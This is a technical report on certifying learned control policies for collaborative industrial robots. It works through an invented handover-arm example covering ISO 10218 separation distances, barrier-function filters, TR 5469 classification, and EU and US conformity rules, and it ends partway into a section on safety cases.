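The new edition also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of 250 mm/s or less and a maximum force of 50 N or less. These must be the machine's physical limits, so slowing down a fast arm with a safety function does not make it Class I. A Class I robot's own safety functions need only PL b. The handover arm has 30 kg of moving mass, so it is in Class II.

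Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N on the smallest contact area in the test, 0.5 cm², produces 100 N/cm², which is below the pain limits from the Mainz study. But Behrens and colleagues later proposed lower clamping limits of 50 N/cm² for the temple and 40 N/cm² for the jaw muscle. By those limits, even a Class I robot could cause pain, and an integrator would still have to check where the robot can trap someone.

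Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the working group that revised the standard, says in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the old version required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) includes speed monitoring, monitored standstill, and limits on stopping time and stopping distance. For complete applications, IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default performance levels as PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop or a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer who chooses a different level must justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

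Because the rule is that only an application can be collaborative, these functions can be part of the robot, or the integrator can add them with external devices. The committee member in ELE Times says that any robot can work in a collaborative application with the right equipment around it, such as a laser scanner.

### How much distance the arm needs

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before a worker can reach it. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* describes how the company Veo Robotics applies the method, with a moving robot assumed to be hazardous and a stationary one assumed to be safe. The arm must keep a protective separation distance, which ISO/TS 15066 calculates as

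> S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts the calculation in a normative annex, so it is now part of the requirements. The table explains each term with invented but plausible values for the handover arm, which moves towards the worker at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance (m) |
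|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Worker's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | Arm's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | Arm's movement while braking evenly | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.13 |
| Z_d | Error in the worker's measured position | Assumed | 0.05 |
| Z_r | Error in the arm's measured position | Assumed | 0.01 |
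| S | Total | | 1.08 |

When a system does not measure a person's speed, the standard assumption is 1.6 m/s. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) uses this value for distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s for shorter distances.

At 0.25 m/s, with a braking time of 0.1 seconds, the handover arm would still need 0.55 m of separation. The worker's movement accounts for most of both distances, so better brakes help mainly by giving the worker less time to move. A worker cannot take a part from a gripper that has to stay half a metre away, so during the handover the arm must either stand still or switch to power and force limiting, moving slowly enough to respect the contact limits.

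The required separation distance depends strongly on the assumed speed of the worker. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) tests a UR5 arm and assumes only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and constant deceleration, the required distance is about 0.35 m. At 1.6 m/s it would be 0.53 m. The paper reports how long the arm was closer than the required distance. This is a sensible way to tune a controller, but a safety function would have had to stop the arm.

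*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two fields. The arm runs at full speed while the outer field is clear, slows proportionally as someone approaches, and stops when they enter the inner field. If the inner field ends at 1.1 m and the outer one at 2.1 m, the arm runs at half speed when a worker is 1.6 m away. The paper uses cameras to map where people spend their time in a cell, then proposes better boundaries for the fields, but the scanner still provides the protection.

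A fixed zone can waste a lot of time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) instead surrounds each of the robot's links with a sphere that grows as the robot speeds up. Production took 11% longer than it did without interventions, a smaller increase than with a conventional method that adjusted speed by distance. A person can walk 16 cm in the 0.1 seconds between recalculations of the spheres, so the reaction time in the formula has to include that delay.

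### Filters and backup controllers

A fixed speed limit slows the arm even when the worker is nowhere near it. A control barrier function allows a more selective filter. It defines a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and at each step the filter chooses the command u closest to the policy's own that satisfies

> dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose h is the distance to the worker's hand minus 0.3 m, and α is 2 per second. At a distance of 0.8 m, h is 0.5 m and the gap may close at up to 1 m/s, so the filter leaves a command of 0.6 m/s towards a stationary hand unchanged. At 0.4 m, it cuts the same command to 0.2 m/s. If the hand is approaching at 0.5 m/s at that distance, the arm has to back away at 0.3 m/s.

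This simple version ignores the time an arm needs to brake. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* therefore builds h from the smallest distance expected before the robot stops. It assumes that the arm keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate, while the person's acceleration stays constant. Real people move more jerkily, so the margin C has to cover the difference. The guarantee depends on C being large enough, so its value has to be justified with measurements of people at work.

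A shield can be much simpler. The ContactRL experiments used one that capped the arm's kinetic energy. It needs the joint speeds and an estimate of the effective mass, but no information about the worker.

A third design leaves the policy in control until a monitor detects trouble, then switches to a simple backup controller, which may do no more than brake. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, describes this arrangement along with barrier functions and fixed limits. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the technical report's text. The monitor must switch while the backup can still reach a safe state. With the stopping values above, the handover arm travels 0.25 m before stopping, so switching 0.2 m from a post would be too late.

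*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor of this kind for cars, to catch wrong outputs that an AI component gives without an error signal. It argues that the monitor provides the diagnostic coverage that functional safety standards require. That is plausible for failures someone can specify, such as a command outside a known range. But coverage is the share of all dangerous faults that the monitor detects, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a neural network can be wrong.

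Each of these designs can serve as a safety function only if its model, sensors and computer are good enough for the required level.

| Design | Model | Sensors | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Must cover braking and the worker's possible movements | Need the worker's position and speed, which is difficult at PL d | Must solve an optimisation problem on time in every cycle |
| Energy shield | Needs an effective mass that is never too low | Joint sensors, which manufacturers can build to PL d | A few arithmetic operations on a safety controller |
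| Backup controller | Needs a reliable stopping distance | Should not share the policy's camera, since a frozen image would mislead both | Monitor and switch must work if the policy's computer crashes |

The energy shield is the easiest of these to certify and the barrier filter the hardest. The barrier filter comes with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only the equations, not how often the processor or a sensor fails. However, TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the benefit of using it.

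### What SGS certified on the Mantis MR-1

In February 2026, Mantis Robotics announced that its MR-1 had become the first fast industrial arm without a fence to receive safety certification to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, an example of how much of a robot these methods can cover. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026) reports that SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, issued the certification. The arm carries up to 5 kg, reaches 900 mm and moves at up to 10 m/s. Its built-in system detects objects within range and adjusts the arm's speed.

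The certification covers the design of the arm as partly completed machinery under ISO 10218-1 and the reliability of the safety functions under ISO 13849-1. The company says there are 47 of these functions, all at PL d. This is a substantial achievement, because an integrator can build on them without proving their reliability again.

The announcement does not mention Part 2 of ISO 10218, which covers finished applications. At 10 m/s, the MR-1 could cover its whole reach in less than a tenth of a second, so the integrator still has to calculate a separation distance from the arm's stopping performance. The integrator must also decide what the gripper may hold. The announcement does not describe any assessment of a learned policy that a customer might run on the arm. The 47 functions would limit such a policy in the same way as a conventional program.

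D2P Magazine repeats Mantis's statement that it is building the safety architecture for AI and humanoids to move from factories into everyday environments. *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* (Leonida, 2026) attributes the arm's awareness of its surroundings to artificial intelligence. Neither article explains whether a learned component takes part in the certified decision to slow down or stop. If one does, the certification is far more significant for this field. According to The Robot Report, Mantis has since presented a two-armed robot, the MR-X, as an extension of the proven technology. Two arms can trap a person between them, so the MR-1's certification cannot be assumed to cover the MR-X.

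### When a certified limit is enough

The case for treating the policy as untrusted can lead to the stronger claim that a certified limit makes the policy's own safety irrelevant. Robots injure people mainly through motion. If a reliable function keeps the motion harmless, how the developer trained the policy and whether the simulator was accurate do not matter. The developer can also retrain the policy every week without losing the safety evidence, because that evidence all concerns the limit.

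A protective function is enough to control hazards that depend only on the quantity it limits, but not hazards that can injure someone while that quantity stays within its limit. Where it is enough, it avoids the enormous number of trials needed to gather direct evidence about the policy.

For example, a speed limit may not protect the worker from a sharp part. If the handover arm's whole moving mass takes part in a collision, 0.25 m/s already exceeds the injury threshold found for an unfinished metal edge in the experiments with pigs' feet. The arm could therefore cut the worker's hand even if a speed limit at PL e works perfectly. The policy also controls the gripper's orientation, which determines whether the edge or the flat side of a bracket leads. A cover over the edge would prevent cuts more reliably than a better policy.

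The arm can also drop what it is carrying. A 2 kg part that falls one metre lands on a foot with about 20 joules, even if the arm is standing still. Ferraro and colleagues mention a gripper with its own load-holding function at PL d, which would prevent many drops, but a handover requires the gripper to let go. The holding function would need a reliable way to detect that the worker has a firm grip, or the policy would still determine when the part falls.

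A stationary robot can still be unsafe if it is clamping someone. If the arm stops with the worker's hand trapped against the bench, the brakes may hold it there. A force limit keeps the pressure down but does not free the hand. ISO's Part 1 has a clause on moving the robot without drive power, and an integrator would have to make sure someone at the bench can do this.

Other hazards have little to do with the arm's motion. A policy might leave a heavy part on the edge of the bench, from which it falls a minute later, or slowly tip an open container of acid. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes the hazards of handling loads that are dangerous by nature, such as acids and molten metal, so complying with it would not cover the acid.

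The integrator therefore has to find a limit or a design change for each hazard. Where neither exists, the safety argument depends on the policy, and the evidence has to come from tests of the policy itself.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Most safety functions on a fixed arm end by applying the brakes and cutting the power. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its controller keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor can release about 530 joules as it falls, roughly a thousand times the impact energy limit for a hand.

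*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies the use of a light curtain to protect people from a humanoid. A light curtain is a row of light beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks one. The required distance between the curtain and the hazard is

> S = K × T + C

where K is the person's approach speed, T the total stopping time and C an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain reacts. T depends on the robot's balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. If it takes 0.5 seconds to stop at one moment and 1.5 seconds at another, the curtain has to allow for the longer time. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and with C at 0.13 m, S rises from 0.93 to 2.53 m. A humanoid that walks towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s adds another 0.75 m in the slower case.

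The paper claims that established methods can assess the curtain and the safety controller, and it aims for components suitable for PL e. It does not claim PL e for the complete robot, and it has no validated PFHd for the robot's own reaction to a stop signal. This distinction is right because a curtain at PL e can send the signal very reliably, but whether the robot then comes safely to rest depends on the balancing policy.

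When a humanoid balances using a learned policy, that policy is therefore part of the safety function, and the integrator can no longer treat it as untrusted. The integrator could instead let the robot fall and keep people out of the area where it could land, but this gives up the close collaboration that a company may have bought it for. The robot could also crouch or sit down before the power goes off, but that movement then needs the same level of assurance as the stop.

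### Learned components that detect people

A learned component can also perform a safety function directly, for instance by detecting the worker and deciding when the arm must slow down. Unlike a laser scanner, which reacts in the same way to a trolley, an elbow and a head, it can respond differently to each. Bricher and Müller used neural networks and a depth camera to locate people near a KUKA arm, and in some versions to tell their body parts apart. When someone comes close enough, their system slows the arm to a speed that should keep any contact within the limits for the nearest body part. In a screwdriving task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology.

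They call it a feasibility study and say that the system is not certified or deployable, partly because of how they measured its reaction time. They had the robot controller flash a light bulb, measured how long the arm took to slow down after the camera saw the flash, and repeated this for 300 seconds with each network. They used the longest delay to calculate the separation distance. But ISO 13849 requires the worst case, including hardware faults and communication delays, and five minutes of measurements cannot establish that.

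The depth camera sometimes reports false distances close to zero, so the program discards all values below a threshold. This could also discard readings from a real hand held very close to the lens.

Even with perfect hardware, the network may fail to recognise a person who is crouching or partly hidden. A PFHd calculated from component reliability does not include this kind of systematic failure. At 30 images a second, a detector that misses the worker in one image in a million does so about once every nine hours. A single miss rarely matters, because the worker can move only about 5 cm before the next image. Many misses in a row are dangerous, and they are more likely than they would be if errors were independent, because successive images look almost the same. Testing alone could not realistically show that such failures happen less than once in a million hours, which is the minimum requirement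 for PL d.

TR 5469 classifies such systems by what the AI does. The last column of the table applies its usage levels to the handover bench.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions within a safety-related system | A network detects the worker and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works within that system but cannot make such decisions | A network reports a dirty scanner window |
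| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the system | A program suggests test cases for the stop |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy changes how often the stop has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it | A policy runs on its own computer, with its behaviour under control |

TR 5469 also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards, while Class II needs additional requirements and methods. For Class III, no known methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III. At level D, the existing standards apply to every class, but there is no accepted way to use Class III technology at any other level.

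The usual route to certification therefore depends on keeping the policy at level D. Running it on a separate computer may not be enough, because TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A policy that constantly commands speeds above its limit fits that description. A developer can make a stronger case for level D by measuring how often the policy triggers the limit and showing that the safety function was designed for that rate.

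For a learned detector at level A1, the report suggests options such as a conventional backup or several different networks that vote. It also describes statistical testing, but cautions that this gives no hard upper bound on the error rate. The detector must finish learning before installation, since the report allows learning during operation only at level D.

TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a detector against it. A technical specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that Part 1 will cover AI within safety functions as well as conventional functions that protect people from AI systems. A post by the IET, a professional body for engineers, describes an approach with fault analysis, statistical performance targets with stated confidence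 levels, and a monitor that detects declining performance during use. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and the draft can still change considerably.

Until the specification is finished, an integrator can use a learned detector alongside a certified scanner. The detector may slow the arm down earlier but may never raise the scanner's limit, so if it misses someone, the scanner still stops the arm. However, this arrangement gives up most of Bricher and Müller's 15% saving, which came from letting the arm move faster than conventional safety technology would allow.

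## What machinery law and standards bodies require

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a state authority to approve each industrial robot before a company sells or uses it. In the EU, the manufacturer assesses the machine, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. An authority may inspect the machine years later or not at all. In practice, a robot is "accepted by a regulator" when its manufacturer has grounds to sign the declaration, any outside body the law requires has issued a certificate, and no authority has objected.

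EU lawmakers explain their reasons for a law in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles. The recitals of the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) describe the manufacturer as best placed to carry out the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail.

The 2006 directive governs new machines until 20 January 2027. Products placed on the market under it before that date can stay on sale, and existing type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire.

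### What Annex III demands of the handover arm

From that date, the finished handover application must meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation. The requirements on moving parts and control systems set no numerical limits on the number of contacts, force or failure rate. The manufacturer must assess the risks and then reduce them in a fixed order: remove the hazard through design, add protective measures for what remains, and finally warn users about the rest. For a sharp bracket, the manufacturer would consider a different shape or a cover first, then a speed limit, and then a warning sign.

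Several requirements bear directly on a learned policy:

- The design must prevent contact with moving parts that could lead to accidents, or the manufacturer must fit guards or protective devices. This does not forbid all contact, and the same clause covers people and machines that interact in a shared space.
- Neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control system's logic may lead to a hazardous situation.
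- The machine must not drop or throw a part it is holding.
- The risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and record any changes to the software installed on it.

The second requirement applies to the whole control system, so it covers the policy even when separate safety functions limit the arm. If the requirement is read literally, no neural network could meet it, because nobody can rule out every wrong output. However, where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, Annex III requires manufacturers only to come as close to it as possible. A certified speed limit is one way to do that, because it makes a wrong command less likely to cause a hazardous movement.

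The manufacturer must complete the technical documentation, often called the technical file, before signing the declaration, and must keep it for at least ten years. An authority can make a reasoned request for source code or programming logic from the file if it needs them to check compliance. But the regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. A neural network's weights hardly fit that definition, so an inspector would learn more from the training and test records.

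These requirements do not exclude simulation as evidence. A developer can include the policy's simulated cost in the file, but reporting that it stayed below 25 is not enough, because the file must connect the cost to a particular hazard and a particular requirement.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A manufacturer can show directly that its product meets the requirements of Annex III, but most rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. The presumption is limited to those requirements, so a standard on laser scanners, for instance, creates no presumption about how firmly a gripper holds a part.

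These standards are voluntary, and under the recitals manufacturers may use other technical solutions if the file demonstrates compliance. Engineers anywhere can use the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as guidance, but it creates a presumption of conformity in the EU only if the Official Journal cites its European version under the new regulation.

The first decision citing standards under the regulation was still in preparation in April 2026, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission on machinery. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a trade association's account of the April meeting, reports that the Commission wanted to carry over the vast majority of existing standards from the directive. Carrying them over would help with familiar matters such as emergency stops, but they were not written with learned safety functions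 in mind.

Official guidance is also incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks the Commission's guide to the regulation, reports that the expert group endorsed four draft chapters on 5 November 2026. One covers protection against tampering and parts of the control system requirements. In October, the editorial group for the Commission's guide had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding even when it is finished.

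### When an outside body must take part

Annex I of the regulation lists the products that need special treatment, and the manufacturer's route depends on where the product appears.

| Place in Annex I | Relevant entries | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Safety components, and systems embedded in machinery, "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" | A notified body must take part |
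| Part B | Protective devices that detect people; logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer alone, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body must take part |
| Not listed | Industrial robots as such | The manufacturer alone |

For Part A, the manufacturer can choose whether a notified body examines the type, approves the company's quality system or verifies the individual unit. If the learning system is embedded in a larger machine, the notified body assesses only the learning system.

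A policy that only chooses how to hand over parts does not trigger third-party assessment under Part A, whether or not it keeps learning, because it is not "ensuring safety functions". If it does keep learning, other rules in Annex III still apply. A control system with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

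Whether a policy performs a safety function depends on what the manufacturer relies on to reduce risk. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the integrator identifies a risk of blows to the head and writes in the file that training with a cost constraint has reduced it, the policy is arguably performing a safety function, because the risk would rise if the policy failed to avoid the head. If the integrator relies on a certified speed limit instead, it need not treat the policy as performing a safety function. The law therefore gives companies a reason not to claim any safety benefit from constrained training, even where the benefit is real.

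### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

If a learned component performs a safety function, the next issue is whether it is "self-evolving". Most developers freeze a network after training, so its weights do not change while the robot works. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", and companies in the field disagree on what it means.

*Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (Metalltechnische Industrie, 2026), slides from the Austrian metal technology industry, treats fully trained AI as outside Part A. It relies on recital 55, which excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a "capability-based" interpretation that does not focus solely on when the learning takes place. Under that interpretation, a network trained before delivery could still fall under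 Part A.

The wording gives the Austrian reading some support. Annex I sets two conditions, machine learning and self-evolving behaviour, and the second would add almost nothing if every trained network were self-evolving. Annex III also refers to a product's "learning phase" and the intended evolution of its behaviour over its lifecycle, which suggests change after delivery.

Recital 55 excludes software only if it cannot learn and was programmed only to execute certain functions. A frozen network meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, because its behaviour came from data. Recital 54 lists dependence on data and opacity among lawmakers' reasons for wanting outside assessment of self-evolving systems, and a network with frozen weights is still opaque and dependent on data.

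The narrower reading fits the text of Annex I better, so a frozen network probably falls outside Part A. A manufacturer should not treat this as settled while the official guide has no agreed chapter on the subject. Even with its weights fixed, a frozen network may store observations of a particular worker and adjust to them over a shift, which brings it closer to a system that evolves in use.

### The AI Act after the changes of 2026

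The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and originally applied to machinery alongside the machinery rules. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments under the AI Act and the machinery rules.

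The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, and on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to obtain a presumption of conformity. EUROGIP stresses that the existing requirements of Annex III apply in full in the meantime.

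The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk. Under Article 6(1), as adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. According to its recitals, a system intended solely for automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function.

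The handover policy looks like automation, but the second half of the definition could still cover it if its failure would endanger the worker. Certified limits weaken that argument for collisions but do little about a dropped part. The policy would still fall outside the high-risk class under the 2024 wording if nothing in the application requires third-party assessment. A learned detector's classification depends on the undefined term "self-evolving". If a frozen detector does not need a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, it may also avoid the AI requirements due in 2028, even though a worker's safety depends on it.

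### The handover arm behind certified limits

In the first version of the example, the integrator treats the policy as untrusted and relies on a laser scanner and a safety controller that the policy cannot override.

The scanner and the safety controller fall under Part B of Annex I when their makers sell them separately. The makers carry out the required assessments and supply the declarations. The integrator combines these devices and the arm into an application. Annex I does not list that application, so the integrator assesses the whole of it itself.

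An integrator may still hire a test house, whose report can strengthen the file but does not count as official approval under the regulation. For example, SGS's certificate for the Mantis arm concerned conformity with standards.

The integrator's file needs evidence about the finished bench, including calculated separation distances, measured collision forces, reliability calculations for each safety function, and tests in which the policy is made to command speeds and positions outside the limits. The file also has to cover hazards that remain when the robot stays within the limits, such as sharp edges, trapped fingers and falling parts. If the integrator can control these hazards with covers, fixtures and a gripper that checks for a secure handover, the policy's violation rate in simulation is only supporting evidence. It can be used to show, for instance, that the policy will not trigger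 the speed limit more often than the safety function's design allows.

If no cover or sensor controls the risk of a dropped part, the integrator may have to rely on the policy to release the part at the right moment. The file must then include direct evidence of how often the policy gets this wrong. By the reasoning above, the release may also count as a safety function, so an application that seemed to need no outside assessment could fall under Part A.

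### The handover arm with learned person detection

In the second version, a neural network detects the worker in camera images and triggers the stop. It replaces the laser scanner, so its failure would increase the risk. The conformity route depends on how the detector learns and who sells it.

| Detector | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Keeps learning at the bench | Part A, with a notified body |
| Frozen, if "self-evolving" includes trained networks | Part A, with a notified body |
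| Frozen, if it does not, and sold as a separate device | Part B; the maker needs a notified body unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements |
| Frozen, if it does not, and built by the integrator into its own application | Apparently no notified body |

The last row follows from a difference between the lists. Part A mentions systems embedded in machinery, but the Part B entry for person-detecting devices does not. The regulation also defines a safety component as one that is placed on the market independently. An integrator that trains its own detector could therefore face less outside scrutiny than a specialist company selling the same network as a separate device. This is a strange result for a safety function, and an integrator would be unwise to rely on it without advice from an authority.

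EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation did not yet exist. Without standards that cover the network's behaviour, the maker of a separate device cannot use self-assessment under Part B, so it currently needs a notified body under either reading of "self-evolving".

The technical file also has to answer questions that the laser scanner's supplier would otherwise have dealt with.

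| Requirement | With certified limits | With learned detection |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous contact | Separation distances based on the scanner's rated performance | Separation distances based on the network's longest delay, with miss rates for crouching, partly hidden and unusually dressed people |
| Faults and logic errors must not create hazards | Tests with wrong commands from the policy | Tests with frozen images, missing images and wrong detections, and evidence for any backup |
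| Protective devices must stop the machine if a component fails | The supplier's reliability data | The same data for camera and computer, plus a way to notice when the network has stopped working properly |
| Identifiable safety software | Versions and settings of the safety controller | Also the network's weights, detection thresholds and image processing |

If the detector counts as self-evolving, Annex III may also require the integrator to enable recording of the detector's safety-related decisions and keep each record for a year. These records would help an investigator work out why the arm failed to stop.

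According to DGUV Forum (2025), a journal of the German accident insurers, classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe, and very small changes in conditions can affect how these systems behave. A notified body can examine the detector, but it still lacks a method for such a proof. It has to decide whether statistical tests, monitoring and a backup together meet requirements that lawmakers wrote in absolute terms. The technical file is easiest to defend if the design keeps the laser scanner and the network can only make the machine's behaviour more cautious.

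### When someone updates the policy

Developers expect to retrain policies, while the declaration of conformity describes a machine at a particular time. The regulation deals with the conflict mainly through the concept of a substantial modification. A physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service is substantial if it meets all these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
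2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. They must carry out the relevant conformity assessment and sign a new declaration. According to the recitals, they need not repeat tests for unaffected parts of an assembly.

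The third condition excludes many updates that a safety engineer would take seriously. The following cases apply the definition to the bench.

| Update | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The integrator installs a retrained policy that its risk assessment foresaw | Not substantial |
| The factory retrains the policy itself and the arm moves more abruptly, but the existing limits are still sufficient | Not substantial, because no new protection is necessary |
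| The factory's new policy hands over sharp parts, and a fixed cover controls the hazard | Probably not substantial, because the safety control system stays the same |
| The factory's new policy reaches into a walkway, so the bench needs another scanner connected to the safety controller | Substantial; the factory becomes the manufacturer |
| The factory retrains the detector and it misses more people, so the bench needs a backup scanner | Substantial, if the manufacturer had not planned the change |

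In the last case, the factory cannot avoid the result by leaving out the backup. The definition asks whether the change requires the protection.

A planned update still needs evidence. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should address software updates that the manufacturer foresees. The integrator could define in advance which parts, speeds and postures an update may use, which tests each version must pass, and which changes will require a new assessment. Merely announcing "regular improvements" in the file would be a poor basis for the assessment. If a new policy passes the defined tests and operates within unchanged limits, it would need only a small addition to the file.

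The same approach gives less freedom with a learned detector, because every update changes the safety function itself. A type-examination certificate covers the design that the notified body examined, and a network with new weights may miss people whom the old one detected. The manufacturer should agree with the notified body on which changes don't need another examination. If safety software changes after the machine enters service, the control system must also keep a log of the uploaded versions available for five years.

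Updates also affect machines not yet sold, because each new unit has to conform when the manufacturer places it on the market. An old declaration does not automatically cover robot arms shipped with a different policy. If the manufacturer discovers that an update has made existing machines non-compliant, it must correct, withdraw or recall them, even if the update did not count as substantial.

### Employers' duties in the United States

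American law makes employers responsible for most of robot safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires them to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty and general rules such as those on machine guarding. It has no specific standard for industrial robots and does not approve them before sale.

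The main technical reference is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American adoption of the revised ISO 10218. Employers can use this voluntary consensus standard to plan protection, and OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. Following it does not create a presumption of conformity like the EU's.

The American factory would need much of the same engineering evidence for the handover arm, but nobody would sign an EU-style declaration covering the whole application. The factory could use its purchase contract to ask the arm's maker and the integrator for test reports. Nobody would have to decide whether retraining counts as a substantial modification. The employer's duty is ongoing, so if a new policy creates a serious recognised hazard, the employer has to deal with it however small the software change.

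This arrangement handles frequent updates more simply than the European one, but it does not guarantee an outside body the chance to examine a learned detector before a worker depends on it. The general duty concerns serious harm, so it offers little guidance on how many bruises or painful contacts are acceptable.

### Humanoid robots and unfinished standards

Legged and humanoid robots fall under the EU's machinery rules even where no dedicated standard exists. Annex I does not list them as such, so a manufacturer may be able to assess a factory humanoid without a notified body. Several ordinary requirements are hard to meet with a machine that falls over when it loses power. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and after a normal stop the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators.

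Annex III allows an operational stop that keeps the actuators powered, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. It also exempts a machine from needing an emergency stop device if one would not reduce the risk. A manufacturer could use these provisions to justify a controlled crouch or a powered standstill. But if a learned policy balances the robot, the policy is part of the safety function and raises the same classification problems as the learned detector.

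ISO 25785-1 is meant to set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, including legged ones. ISO had not published it by September 2026. Manufacturers can use a draft to help identify hazards, but it may still change, and claiming conformity with a draft carries much less weight than claiming conformity with a published standard. Once published, the standard would give a presumption of conformity in the EU only if it were also cited in the Official Journal.

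China approved standards for humanoid robots in 2026. Under Chinese law, companies must comply with national standards marked GB, while those marked GB/T are recommended and generally voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes them binding. A buyer who receives a certificate under one of the humanoid standards should check whether the standard is GB or GB/T and whether it sets limits for falls and contact with people, since a certificate for terminology or performance tests would be little evidence about the risk of injury.

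## Building the safety argument for a learned policy

The technical file for the handover bench may contain force measurements, reliability calculations, simulation results and certificates without making clear why they show that the risk is acceptable. An assurance case states that reasoning, the assumptions behind it and the findings that would overturn it.

Rail, nuclear and car companies have used safety cases for years, but *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes them as rare in machinery manufacturing. Wolny, Vock and colleagues found no detailed published safety case for AI in a machine.

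### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from a model of argument that Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. The table applies the parts of Toulmin's model to one small claim about the handover arm, with invented numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
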